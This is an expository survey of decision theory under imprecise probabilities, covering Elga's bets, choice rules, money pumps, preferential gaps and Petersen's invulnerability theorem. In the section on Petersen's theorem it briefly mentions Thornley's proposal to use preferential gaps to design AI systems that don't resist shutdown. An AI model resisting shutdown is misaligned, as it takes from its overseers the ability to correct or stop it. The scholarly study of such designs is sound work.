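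Elga admits that he has no further argument for his premise and asks readers to imagine such an agent vividly. Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld had already taken the opposite view. Levi thought an agent had no obligation to use the same prior for both decisions. Seidenfeld repeated a story that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would refuse both a bet on an event and a bet against it, even if each risked one dollar to win two. Seidenfeld replied that such cowards may be rational.

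The premise also does not follow from the principle that an agent should never choose an option when another is better in every outcome. Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that accepting both bets is better in every outcome than refusing both, but that the agent never faces a choice between these two options, because it decides about A first and about B afterwards.

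### Elga's dilemma

Elga challenges defenders of sets of priors to explain how such a set should guide choice. He argues that permissive rules, such as E-admissibility and maximality, are too weak because they let the agent refuse both bets.

Strict rules give the agent an exact price for every bet. Under the midpoint rule, for example, an agent whose range for H is 0.10 to 0.80 bets as if the probability were 0.45. It accepts both of Elga's bets, expecting to gain $3.75 from A and $1.25 from B, and it values a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. Elga objects that evidence too vague to support an exact probability is also too vague to support an exact price.

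*Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) concedes that the midpoint rule is worse than Elga had thought. He had claimed that it makes an agent bet like someone with a single prior, but the philosopher Sarah Moss found a counterexample. In a simple case of the problem, an agent knows only that exactly one of three outcomes will happen. Its probability for each ranges from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.50, so it will pay up to $0.50 for a $1 ticket on each. If it judges the tickets one at a time, it can end up paying $1.50 for three tickets that together return exactly $1. An agent that follows the midpoint rule therefore collects the sure gain from bets A and B but is exposed to a sure loss on other bets.

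### Narrowing, planning and judging sequences

Elga considers three ways to let the agent refuse either bet without letting it refuse both.

Under the first proposal, acting narrows the agent's beliefs. When the agent refuses bet A, it discards every prior that favoured accepting, so its range for H becomes 0.60 to 0.80. All the remaining priors favour bet B, so it accepts. This works because the remaining priors support everything the agent has done so far. But the agent has changed its mind about H without learning anything relevant to H. Elga compares this to someone who is unsure whether it will rain and becomes confident that it will by putting on a poncho instead of a suede jacket.

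In the second, the agent's beliefs stay the same, but when it refuses A it plans to accept B, and it then follows that plan. In the third, refusing one bet and then the other is irrational as a sequence, even though neither refusal is irrational on its own.

Elga objects to both with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and is very unsure whether it will rain. In one situation, a bookie offers her bet B after she has refused bet A. In the other, the bookie offers her only bet B. She has the same beliefs and owns no bets in either situation, and accepting or refusing B affects her money in the same way. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B in one situation and let her refuse it in the other. If breaking a plan made Sally feel guilty, she would have a reason to keep it, but she cares only about money. To Elga, a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible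 than a bare rule against breaking mirrors.

### What each rule does with the two bets

Whether the agent gets the $5 depends on its choice rule and on what it takes into account. It can judge each bet alone, judge bet B together with any bet it already holds, or do the latter and also work out what it will do about B before deciding about A.

| Rule | Each bet alone | With existing holdings | With holdings and looking ahead |
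|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | refuses both | refuses both | refuses both |
| Worst-case | refuses both | refuses both | accepts both |
| Maximality or E-admissibility | may refuse both | may refuse both | may refuse both |
| Midpoint | accepts both | accepts both | accepts both |

Under the worst-case rule, an agent that considers its holdings but not its future choices refuses A, because A's lower expectation is −$5. It then refuses B, whose lower expectation is −$7.50. An agent that looks ahead begins with the last decision:

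| | Accepts B | Refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| Already holds A | +$5 | −$5 |
| Has refused A | −$7.50 | $0 |

The table shows the lower expectation of the agent's total. The agent will accept B if it holds A and refuse it otherwise. The first decision is therefore a choice between $5 and nothing, so the agent accepts A and then B. To do this, it needs to consider its holdings and look ahead. If it looked ahead but judged B on its own, it would expect to refuse B and so would refuse A.

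Looking ahead doesn't help the agent under the unanimity rule. Suppose it already holds A. Adding B would guarantee it $5, but under the prior that gives H a probability of 0.10, A alone has an expected gain of $12.50, so the agent would refuse B. It foresees that accepting A would leave it with A alone, so it refuses A too. The agent would accept both bets if the bookie offered them as a package, because together they gain $5 under every prior.

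Maximality and E-admissibility permit the agent to accept or refuse B whatever it did about A, so it can't tell in advance what it will do. Chandler proves that an agent using either rule may refuse both bets even if it is certain that it will choose rationally later. Suppose it thinks that accepting A won't change how likely it is to accept B. Accepting A then changes its expected total by 15 − 25p, just as it would if A were the only bet. The agent may refuse A, because refusing is best under a prior that gives H a probability of 0.80. When B is offered, it may refuse that bet too, because refusing is best under a prior that gives H a probability of 0.10.

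### The worst-case reply

In his original paper, Elga wrote that the worst-case rule is one of the rules that can let an agent refuse both bets. He withdrew this claim in his errata and credited the correction to Seidenfeld and to Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich.

Chandler proves that the worst-case rule never leads the agent to refuse both bets, whatever its range for H. Let a be the lower end of that range. If a is greater than 0.40, bet B has a positive expectation under every prior, so an agent that has refused A will accept B. If a is 0.40 or less, the lower expectation of the agent's total is at most zero if it refuses A. It is at least $5 if the agent accepts A, because it can always add B, so it accepts A.

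The proof assumes the agent is certain that it will choose rationally later, that it will remember its first decision and that its beliefs about H won't change. The agent must also know its own priors. Chandler argues that Elga gives no reason to demand that an agent accept at least one bet when these conditions fail.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that an agent with a set of priors can make reasonable sequences of decisions. But looking ahead has a drawback, which Bradley and Steele (2015) examine in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with one prior never does worse in expectation by looking at free evidence before it decides. Bradley and Steele show that this result doesn't extend to the plausible existing rules for agents with sets of priors. Elga makes the same complaint about the worst-case rule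 in his errata. One example is the agent that would pay $0.38 not to see how a coin landed, so that it wouldn't later sell its ticket cheaply.

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) extends this complaint to a much wider class of agents. Suppose an agent would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on some obscure event U, and would rather bet on tails than against U. The worst-case rule often produces this pattern. The agent can find out whether the coin and U match (the coin lands heads and U happens, or it lands tails and U doesn't).

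If they match, a bet on heads wins exactly when a bet on U does, and a bet on tails wins exactly when a bet against U does, so the agent has no reason to prefer one bet to the other in either pair. If they don't match, a bet on heads wins exactly when a bet against U does, and a bet on tails wins exactly when a bet on U does. The agent may then no longer prefer heads to U, in which case it loses its first preference whatever it learns. If it still prefers heads to U, it in effect prefers a bet against U to a bet on tails, so it loses its second preference whatever it learns.

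Either way, the agent knows beforehand that it will lose one of its preferences. If it holds the bet it currently prefers and expects an offer to switch once it learns the answer, it will pay a small fee not to find out. It could have kept the same bet for free by refusing to switch. Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent can rank any two bets and can't commit to refusing the switch. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a unanimity agent, which can't rank many pairs of bets, or to a worst-case agent that can follow a plan.

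The errata matter for anyone who relies on Elga's conclusion. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, endorses that conclusion. It uses the conclusion to dismiss an argument that nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to another, because the argument relies on unsharp probabilities. But bets A and B alone can't justify dismissing the argument, since a worst-case agent can have unsharp probabilities and still collect the $5.

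### Can the agent predict its own choices?

*Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani, 2016) objects to the worst-case reply on the grounds that people with imprecise probabilities usually can't predict their own bets. Someone with no firm opinion about rain on a distant New Year's Day might buy a $1 ticket on it for $0.45, or refuse on a whim. Mahtani imagines a bookie who offers this person two tickets at ten o'clock, one for $0.50 and one for $0.51. The person buys both, but the betting slips blow away. When the bookie repeats the offers five minutes later, the person may refuse both, despite having the same evidence. Someone this changeable can't predict at the first bet what they will do at the second.

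This is a fair description of many people, but it doesn't show that a set of priors makes an agent unpredictable. Mahtani allows that an agent could adopt a fixed policy for cases its evidence leaves open. An agent that consistently follows the worst-case rule, and starts without a ticket, will refuse to buy at $0.45 every time. It will also refuse to sell at that price, as Smith's two prices describe, so it isn't acting on a precise opinion.

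Mahtani's argument is also a problem for Elga. If an agent can have a precise probability and still bet erratically, then it may have one and still refuse both A and B. If a precise probability requires steady betting, then nearly everybody is irrational, because nearly everybody bets erratically on questions like the weather years from now. Elga could say that only a perfectly rational agent bets steadily. Mahtani replies that this doesn't explain why refusing both bets seems foolish by everyday standards, which ordinary people can meet.

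### Choosing the first bet to protect the second

Sud proposes a rule for agents that can't predict what they will do next. An agent may take an action only if it begins a plan that is best under at least one of its priors. If some actions guarantee that the agent will complete such a plan whatever permitted choices it makes later, it must take one of those actions.

Accepting both bets is best if the probability of H is between 0.40 and 0.60, accepting A alone is best below that range, and accepting B alone is best above it. Refusing both is never best. An agent that accepts A will complete one of the good plans whatever it does about B, but an agent that refuses A may later refuse B as well. So Sud's rule requires the agent to accept A and then lets it either accept or refuse B. The rule also treats Sally the same way in both situations, because it doesn't depend on past decisions.

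Sud proves that this works for any finite series of two-way choices between bets on a single event, if the agent knows the whole series in advance. Each choice has a break-even probability at which its two options are equally good, such as 0.60 for bet A and 0.40 for bet B. Sud takes the last choice whose break-even probability lies within the agent's range and shows that every choice the rule permits is best under the prior with that probability. For Elga's bets, this prior gives H a probability of 0.40, so accepting A has an expected gain of $5 and accepting B has an expected gain of zero.

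The proof also implies that the agent can't suffer a sure loss in such a series if it may refuse every bet. Refusing everything has an expected value of zero, so a plan that is best under some prior must have an expected value of at least zero under that prior. A sure loss would have a negative expected value under every prior. The safety proof for the unanimity rule also relies on one prior that supports all the agent's choices.

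The rule has odd consequences. If the bookie offered B first, the agent would have to accept B instead of A. If the agent's twin made the second decision, with all the money still going to the agent, the rule would allow the agent to refuse A, although the money at stake would be the same. Sud replies that judgements of rationality do seem to depend on whether the same agent makes both decisions.

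A more serious problem is that the agent can't always protect its second choice by how it makes the first. Sud describes a game show in which a contestant, whose probability for an event ranges from 0 to 1, picks one of doors 1, 2 and 3 and then one of doors 4, 5 and 6. The table shows the total prize if the event happens, followed by the total prize if it doesn't.

| | Door 4 | Door 5 | Door 6 |
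|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | $13, $1 | $5, $9 | $11, $7 |
| Door 2 | $9, $6 | $1, $14 | $7, $12 |
| Door 3 | $12, $3 | $4, $11 | $10, $9 |

Whichever door the contestant picks first, it may end up with a pair that returns less in both cases than another pair it could have picked. Each of doors 4, 5 and 6 is best under some prior at the second choice, so the contestant may pick any of them. Doors 1 and 5 return less in both cases than doors 2 and 6, and so do doors 3 and 5. Doors 2 and 4 return less in both cases than doors 1 and 6.

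A worst-case contestant that looks ahead doesn't have this problem. It knows it will later choose door 6 whatever it chooses first, so it starts with door 3, which gives it the best guaranteed total, $9.

Sud also describes a shorter puzzle, suggested by Seamus Bradley, with bets A and B. The agent must first attach a $1 bonus to one of them and then choose one to accept. If it accepts the other bet, it gets $1 less in every outcome than if it had attached the bonus to that bet. Because an extra dollar doesn't settle which bet is better, a permissive agent may make this mistake whichever bet it improves.

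### Acting on one prior at a time

Lennertz's *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* describes Moss as holding that an agent with imprecise beliefs must identify with a precise one when it has to act. If it identifies with a prior that gives H a probability of 0.80, it refuses A and accepts B. To refuse both, it would have to identify with a different prior before the second bet.

Moss argues that refusing both of Elga's bets can be reasonable if the agent genuinely changes its mind between them, which typically takes time and effort. Mahtani accepts this but points out that the bets come in quick succession and concern a question that isn't worth agonising over, so an agent that refused both couldn't justify doing so by a change of mind.

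It is hard to say what identifying with a prior involves, and Lennertz notes that Moss says little about it. It could mean believing the prior, in which case the agent no longer has imprecise beliefs, or only using the prior for one decision, in which case the agent may use another for the next. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), by the philosopher Richard Bradley, includes a proposal of the second kind. *How to be imprecise and yet immune to sure loss* describes it as adopting a precise stand-in when making a decision and abandoning it afterwards.

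An agent that switches stand-ins between decisions can lose money for certain, not just miss a gain. If it used 0.80 for one decision and 0.10 for the next, it could buy tickets on H and not-H for $0.60 each, the same sure loss that maximality permits. To avoid this, it must use the same stand-in for all bets that could combine into a loss, or make its choices agree in some other way.

### Keeping to a plan

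Defenders of plan-following, such as Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, reject Elga's verdict on Sally. They argue that agents who keep their plans do better at getting what they want. Michael Bratman objects that keeping a plan when breaking it would serve the agent better is like following a rule for its own sake, and Elga finds this objection convincing.

That objection is weaker for an agent with a set of priors. If Sally has refused A and planned to accept B, accepting B is better than refusing it according to some of her priors and worse according to others, so she can keep the plan without doing anything that is worse according to all of them. The plan decides between options that her beliefs don't rank, and it prevents her from ending up with nothing when she could have had $5.

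A unanimity agent can also collect the $5 if it treats its plan as its present position. Before the first bet, switching to a plan to accept both gains $5 under every prior, so the agent adopts that plan. Once it has accepted A, dropping B would change its expected total by 10 − 25p, which ranges from −$10 to +$7.50 across its priors, so it keeps to the plan.

Elga's objection can be raised again in a new form, because an agent that already owned A would refuse a surprise offer of B, even though the money at stake would be the same. But a unanimity agent's choices already depend on its starting position, and this dependence stops it from selling its tickets too cheaply.

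Following plans in this way doesn't expose the agent to a sure loss. The plan it adopts has an expected value of zero or more under every prior, and so does any change it makes to that plan. The total expected value is therefore also zero or more under every prior.

This requires the bookie to make the offers the agent is counting on. A dishonest bookie could buy a ticket on H from the agent for $0.40 after promising to sell it back for $0.30, and then sell the agent a ticket for $0.60 after promising to buy it back for $0.70. If the bookie breaks both promises, the agent loses $0.20 whether or not H happens. An agent with a single prior would lose money in the same way if it trusted the bookie. In both cases the agent has treated a broken promise as a polar event, so it should rely only on offers the bookie can't withdraw.

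## Can the agent be led through swaps to something worse?

The freedom that lets an agent refuse both of Elga's bets can also cost it money it already has. Suppose the agent whose probability for H ranges from 0.10 to 0.80 chooses by maximality and owns a $1 ticket on H. A bookie offers to buy the ticket for $0.45 and, if the agent accepts, offers to sell it back for $0.50. If the agent accepts both offers, it ends up with the same ticket and $0.05 less than it started with.

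| The agent holds | If H happens | If H doesn't happen | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket | $1 | $0 | $0.10 to $0.80 |
| The cash | $0.45 | $0.45 | $0.45 |
| The ticket less $0.05 | $0.95 | −$0.05 | $0.05 to $0.75 |

The first swap raises expected value under priors near 0.10, and the second raises it under priors near 0.80, so maximality and E-admissibility permit each swap. An agent that accepts both gets its ticket back and is $0.05 poorer whether or not H happens. A worst-case agent would sell the ticket but then keep the cash, because the lower expectation of the ticket less $0.05 is only $0.05.

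The first swap avoids an expected loss only if the probability of H is at most 0.45, and the second only if it is at least 0.50, so no single prior supports both. The bookie could also take much more than $0.05 a round, because maximality permits the agent to sell the ticket for just over $0.10 and buy it back for just under $0.80, a loss of almost $0.70. An agent with a wider range of probabilities can lose more each round.

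### Why indifference is safe

Philosophers call a sequence of trades like this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022) analyses this one in *Money-Pump Arguments* as the "Single-Souring Money Pump", where a souring is a change that makes an option slightly worse.

The swaps don't work on an agent that is merely indifferent between the ticket and the cash. If its only prior gives H a probability of 0.45, it values the two equally and may accept the first swap. But it values the ticket less $0.05 at $0.40, so it refuses the second swap, and it would refuse even if the bookie asked for only a cent. Anyone who is indifferent between the ticket and the cash, and prefers the ticket to the soured ticket, must also prefer the cash to the soured ticket.

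This inference fails for options that the agent can't rank. The cash is unranked against both the ticket and the soured ticket, although the ticket is better than the soured one. Gustafsson treats this insensitivity to small changes as the mark of a "preferential gap". Without it, he argues, gaps would not differ from indifference in practice, because an agent with gaps would be no easier to exploit than an indifferent one. However, in *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude that arguments that use small changes to detect gaps need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

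### What the bookie can count on

Maximality permits the swaps but doesn't require them. After selling the ticket, the agent may keep the cash, leaving the bookie with a ticket that cost $0.45 and may turn out worthless. Gustafsson calls a money pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, and he concedes that non-forcing pumps are implausible ways to exploit anyone. The bookie can count on the $0.05 only if the agent takes the swaps its rule permits.

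Deciding at random gives the agent little protection if the bookie can repeat an offer. Suppose the agent has sold its ticket and tosses a coin to decide each time the bookie offers to sell it back. If the bookie makes the offer ten times before anyone learns whether H happened, the chance that the agent refuses every time is less than one in a thousand. An agent that always keeps what it has can't lose this way. Whether an agent can be exploited therefore depends on how it settles choices that its beliefs leave open, as well as on the beliefs themselves.

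### Bewley's inertia

The simplest defence is the strict form of Bewley's unanimity rule, which *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes as an inertia condition that favours a default option. The agent keeps its ticket because selling at $0.45 loses $0.35 in expectation under the prior that gives H a probability of 0.80, so the second offer never arises. The agent needs to remember only what it owns. The same rule keeps it safe over any finite sequence of bets if it updates prior by prior.

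Whether the agent loses money can depend on what it treats as the default. Suppose the bookie announces that the first swap will go ahead unless the agent objects, and later says the same of the second. If the agent treats whatever happens without its intervention as the default, it will object to neither and will lose $0.05. To be safe, it must treat its current holdings as the default, so that it never accepts a trade just by staying silent.

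Because of inertia, the agent misses some sure gains. If the bookie offered to buy the ticket for $0.45 and then sell it back for $0.40, accepting both offers would earn the agent $0.05 for certain. But the agent would refuse the first offer, just as it refuses Elga's bets, unless it could count on both offers and adopt a plan to accept them. Its choices also depend on what it already owns.

### Remembering what it turned down

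A second, less restrictive defence lets the agent choose freely between unranked options, as long as it never chooses anything that is worse, under every prior, than an option it has already turned down. The agent can sell its ticket for $0.45, but it has then turned down the ticket, so it can't later accept the ticket minus $0.05, and it ends up with the cash.

If the agent learns nothing between swaps, it needs to remember only its starting position to avoid a sure loss. Any position that loses money in every outcome is worse than the start, and the agent can always refuse the swap that leads to it. But if the agent has forgotten the start, or has inherited the cash from another agent without a record of how that agent came to hold it, it can again be led into a sure loss.

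New information makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose the agent pays $0.49 for a ticket and then learns that the ticket will almost certainly lose. Keeping it and selling it for a few cents are now both worse than never having bought it, so the rule forbids both. To avoid this, the agent has to compare complete plans using what it knew when all of them were still available.

The rule also treats agents with the same beliefs and holdings differently. Someone who has always had $0.45 in cash may pay $0.50 for the ticket, but someone who got the cash by selling the ticket may not. Elga's objection to binding plans applies here too.

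### Acting on one prior throughout

The third defence is to pick one prior and use it for every decision, updating it by Bayes' rule. An agent that picks 0.80 keeps the ticket, while one that picks 0.10 sells the ticket and keeps the cash. The agent would not make both swaps under any single prior, but it must remember which one it picked, because switching priors between bets can cause a sure loss.

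This agent also collects at least one of Elga's bets, and it never pays to avoid information. But it has given up the caution that was the reason for having a set of priors. Once it has picked 0.80, it will pay $0.79 for a ticket worth $0.10 under its low prior, even though its evidence did not favour the high prior.

Whether this is a large sacrifice depends on what the set represents. Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) distinguishes incomplete preferences from indeterminate ones. If the agent's preferences are indeterminate, it does rank the ticket and the cash, but which it ranks higher is unsettled. The sale is a mistake if the probability of H is above 0.45, and the repurchase is a mistake if it is below 0.50, so at least one of the two swaps is a mistake however the ranking is settled. An agent that sees its own beliefs this way has a reason to refuse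 the sequence even before it has decided which swap is wrong.

| Defence | Must remember | Sells at $0.45? | Then buys back at $0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | what it owns | no | offer doesn't arise |
| Nothing worse than an option turned down | what it turned down | may | no |
| One prior throughout | which prior it picked | only if its prior is at most 0.45 | no |

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

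Gustafsson argues that a rational agent can't have preferential gaps. He accepts that a careful agent can escape the two swaps. It would keep the ticket at the first offer, since selling might leave it with the soured ticket and can't leave it with anything it prefers to the ticket. His "Precaution Money Pump" uses this caution against the agent. In the ticket and cash example, the pump consists of four offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealing.

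| Offer | If the agent accepts, it ends up with |
|---|---|
| First | the ticket less $0.05 |
| Second | the ticket less $0.10 |
| Third | $0.45 |
| Fourth | $0.40 |

We can work out what a cautious agent does by reasoning backward from the last of the four offers. There, the ticket and $0.40 are unranked, so it might choose either. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave it with $0.40, which is worse than $0.45, and can't leave it with anything it prefers to $0.45, so it would accept. The second offer is then in effect a choice between the ticket less $0.10 and $0.45, which are also unranked, so it might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave it with the ticket less $0.10, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the ticket less $0.05. So it accepts the first offer and pays $0.05 to keep a ticket that it could have kept for free by refusing all four.

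The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that the usual pumps work only if the agent treats each choice as its last. This pump requires an agent that looks ahead, so the objection doesn't apply, but the agent must also have no settled way of choosing between unranked options. An agent that follows inertia knows it will keep its ticket at the fourth offer, so it can safely refuse the other three. The memory rule also makes it safe to refuse the first offer, because the agent can't take $0.40 after turning down $0.45, or pay $0.10 after refusing to pay $0.05.

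Gustafsson rules out these replies with a premise he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. By the second swap, the original ticket is no longer available, so it doesn't matter that the agent once turned it down. He adds that if the agent regrets anything, it should regret selling the ticket, because that was when it gave up something better than what it ended up with. He grants that his argument would fail if a rational agent had to stick to its own tie-breaking rule.

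Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions, so their conclusions aren't theorems. He thinks one of the assumptions behind the argument against gaps is probably false. He also notes that philosophers argue that rational agents satisfy certain axioms, whereas AI safety researchers predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy them.

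Separability is hard to defend for an agent with a set of priors. The sunk-cost fallacy is a fault because it leads people to choose an option they have reason to think worse. When the agent refuses to buy its ticket back, neither option is worse under every prior, so it can take its history into account without choosing something it considers worse, and doing so saves it $0.05. Designers of an artificial agent can also build in this memory whether or not philosophers decide that using it is rational.

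### Would the agent choose to fill its gaps?

Even if nobody can force the agent to lose, it might do better by voluntarily filling the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue this in *Why Not Subagents?*, reversing Wentworth's previous view. Four years earlier, in *Why Subagents?*, he described an agent that prefers whichever of two pizzas it already has. He argued that nothing was wrong with such an agent and that it could be seen as a committee whose members each have a veto. An agent that follows the unanimity rule is such a committee, with its priors as the members.

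In the later post, John and David share a pizza and trade only when both agree. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up his veto, they could go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom.

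John and David have to balance the swaps they accept so that both gain on average. Wentworth and Lorell give John utilities of 2 for mushroom, 3 for pepperoni and 1 for anchovy, and David 1, 2 and 3 in the same order. Suppose that the pair hold mushroom and are offered anchovy a quarter of the time, and hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni the rest of the time. If they always accept, David's average utility is 2.25, down from 2.50 if they always refuse. If they accept every anchovy offer but only a third of the pepperoni offers, they still have anchovy three-quarters of the time, and pepperoni replaces mushroom in the other quarter. Compared with always refusing, John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.50 and David's from 2.50 to 2.75.

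Wentworth and Lorell claim that a contract like this is available whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. The ticket, the soured ticket and the cash fit this pattern. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such preferences are unstable and that an agent able to bind itself will end up maximising a single utility function.

Suppose that an agent with a set of priors has finitely many plans, can randomise among them, and keeps adopting changes that every prior favours until none remain. Its final plan then has the highest expected value under some weighted average of its priors, so in that set of trades it behaves as if it had picked this average at the start. The proof uses a separating hyperplane, as does the proof of Walley's theorem.

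The loss in this argument is a missed gain, and no bookie profits from it. Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as informal and list several weaknesses. The committee trades short-sightedly but plans ahead when it writes contracts. Its members must also agree about which offers are likely, or no contract may suit them all. This is harder to satisfy here than in the pizza example, because this committee's members are beliefs, which may differ about the bookie as much as about H.

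### Petersen's theorem

Wentworth and Lorell returned to the question because Thornley had proposed using preferential gaps to design AI systems that don't resist shutdown. Petersen (2023) replied to Wentworth and Lorell in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with a proof that an agent can have preferential gaps and still never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. He calls such an agent invulnerable.

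The proof concerns a particular rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. A plan is permissible at some point if it meets two conditions:

- It is strongly maximal among the plans still available.
- No other such plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

Strong maximality comes from Richard Bradley (2015). It discards every option that is worse than another, then every option that the agent finds exactly as good as a discarded one, and so on. The second step makes the rule a version of the memory defence that compares plans instead of single options. In the two swaps, it rules out selling the ticket and buying it back, because keeping the ticket was a better plan.

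Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences don't change and that it values a plan by averaging over the plan's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The preferences needn't be transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. If the agent follows its favourite permissible plan from each point, the theorem also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The theorem holds without this requirement if the agent works backwards from the final choices. Working backwards with strong maximality alone isn't enough, so the second condition is essential.

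The theorem doesn't strictly cover the agent with a set of priors, because Petersen's agent has precise beliefs and the gaps are in its values. But the agent with a set of priors still can't follow a plan that is certain to lose if it follows only plans that were maximal at the start and could have refused every offer.

Nor will the agent's later beliefs tell it to abandon a maximal plan. If some change after a piece of evidence were better under every updated prior, the plan with that change built in would have been better under every prior at the start. (This assumes that every prior gives the evidence a positive probability.)

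### Does the protection remove the gaps?

A rule that blocks every bad sequence might make the agent act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. Suppose the agent sells its ticket for $0.45 and then gets a surprise offer to swap that cash for the ticket less $0.05. It can't rank the two options, but the rule requires it to keep the cash, as if it preferred the cash.

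Petersen proves a limit on how far new offers can trammel the agent. If options fall into classes, and the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class, then it can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. This result assumes that comparability is transitive, which it usually isn't for an agent with a set of priors. The ticket and $0.45 are each better than $0.05 under every prior, so the agent can compare either one with $0.05, but it can't compare them with each other. The bound therefore doesn't apply to an agent that can trade tickets for any amount of cash.

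In the comments on the post, Wentworth objects that the rule does all its trammelling at the beginning, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Another commenter points out that a gap may not leave even the first choice open. If the agent knows it can sell its ticket for $0.45 and buy it back for $0.40, Petersen's rule allows it to end up with either $0.45 or the ticket plus $0.05. It has to sell first in either case, even though it can't rank the ticket against $0.45.

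Petersen replies that choices don't reveal preferences so directly. An agent that picks the cash today may pick the ticket when it next faces the same options, which a complete ranking with a strict preference for the cash would not predict. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) also distinguishes psychological preferences, which are naturally incomplete, from the preferences that economists infer from choices, which aren't. Petersen returns to the problem in a forthcoming article, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, which looks for the most permissive rule that an agent with incomplete but transitive preferences can use.

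The agent can act on a high probability for one question and a low one for an unrelated question without risking a sure loss. But if it sells a ticket on H for $0.45 today and buys it back for $0.50 tomorrow because it treats the second offer as a new problem, it loses $0.05 whether or not H is true. A bookie can wait until the agent has forgotten the first trade before offering the second, so to avoid such losses the agent has to treat all its bets on H as parts of one problem.

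## What happens when betting never ends or the truth lies outside the set?

The proof that a unanimity agent is safe over a sequence of bets applies to a fixed number of rounds, with results evaluated under the agent's own priors. The agent can still lose money if the betting has no last round or if all its priors are wrong.

### A bookie with unlimited credit

Suppose each round has its own event H, and every prior gives H a probability between 0.10 and 0.80 whatever happened in earlier rounds. A bookie sells the agent tickets on H at the agent's buying price of $0.10. If H doesn't happen, the bookie keeps $0.10 per ticket and stops. If H happens, the bookie loses $0.90 per ticket and sells ten times as many tickets in the next round.

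| Round | Tickets sold | Bookie's total if H doesn't happen | Bookie's total if H happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +$1 | −$9 |
| 2 | 100 | +$1 | −$99 |
| 3 | 1,000 | +$1 | −$999 |
| 4 | 10,000 | +$1 | −$9,999 |

Every prior gives the bookie at least a 0.20 chance of winning each round, so the chance that it loses all of the first k rounds is at most 0.80ᵏ. That is about 11 per cent for 10 rounds and two in ten billion for 100. The event that the bookie loses forever is therefore polar, and quasi-surely the agent ends up $1 poorer. Yet no bet had a negative expected payoff for the agent under any of its priors. This isn't strictly a sure loss, because the agent would win every round if H always happened, but every prior gives that sequence probability zero.

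The plan fails if there is a last round. After N rounds, the agent has gained 10ᴺ − 1 dollars if H happened every time and has lost $1 otherwise. If a prior gives the winning run a probability of w, the agent's expected gain is

w(10ᴺ − 1) − (1 − w) = 10ᴺw − 1.

Since w is at least 0.10ᴺ, the expected gain is never negative. Under the prior that always gives H a probability of 0.80, it is 8ᴺ − 1, or more than a billion dollars for ten rounds. As N grows, the expected gain depends on a larger and larger prize that the agent is less and less likely to win. If the betting never ends, the agent never collects the prize.

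The bookie also needs the minimum chance of winning. If one prior made H certain in every round, the bookie would lose forever under that prior.

The same plan works against an agent with a single prior. With a fair coin, it is the familiar gambling strategy of doubling the stake after every loss. The remedy is to limit the bookie's credit. If the bookie can lose no more than $999, it can play only three rounds. Its chance of winning the $1 is then 0.999 if H always has probability 0.10, and 0.488 if H always has probability 0.80. If it doesn't win, it loses $999.

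No other plan gives this bookie a better chance under the low prior. *STaR-Bets* (2025) uses Markov's inequality to show that someone who starts with $1, never goes into debt and plays a fair or unfavourable game has at most a δ chance of finishing with 1/δ dollars or more. By the same inequality, a bookie who starts with $999 has at most a 999 in 1,000 chance of finishing with $1,000.

### Infinitely many bets at once

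A bookie could also offer infinitely many bets at once. The agent's safety then depends on whether its priors are countably additive. A probability is finitely additive if the chance that one of finitely many incompatible events happens is the sum of their separate chances. Countable additivity extends this rule to infinite sequences of incompatible events.

Suppose someone draws a positive whole number, and the agent gives every number probability zero, as a finitely additive probability can. The agent will sell tickets that each pay $1 if their number is drawn, charging $0.25 for the ticket on 1, $0.125 for the ticket on 2, and half as much for each number after that, because it expects to gain from each sale. If the bookie buys finitely many tickets, they may all lose, but if the bookie buys every ticket, the agent collects $0.50 and pays out $1 whichever number is drawn.

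This can't happen to an agent with countably additive priors. Each of its priors gives the numbers probabilities that add up to 1. Under the unanimity rule, the agent charges at least each prior's probability for every ticket, so it collects at least $1 in total.

The usual definition of avoiding sure loss doesn't cover this problem because, as Miranda states it, it applies only to finite combinations of gambles. De Finetti defended lotteries like this one. According to *Beyond finite additivity*, he argued that because an agent may treat finitely many outcomes as equally likely, or spread its probability evenly over an interval, it should also be free to treat infinitely many numbers alike. Countable additivity would force it to give nearly all the probability to a finite number of them. The article calls his position somewhat plausible but says it clearly conflicts with his own ban on Dutch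 books. Teddy Seidenfeld and Mark Schervish had argued in 1983 that the two conflict.

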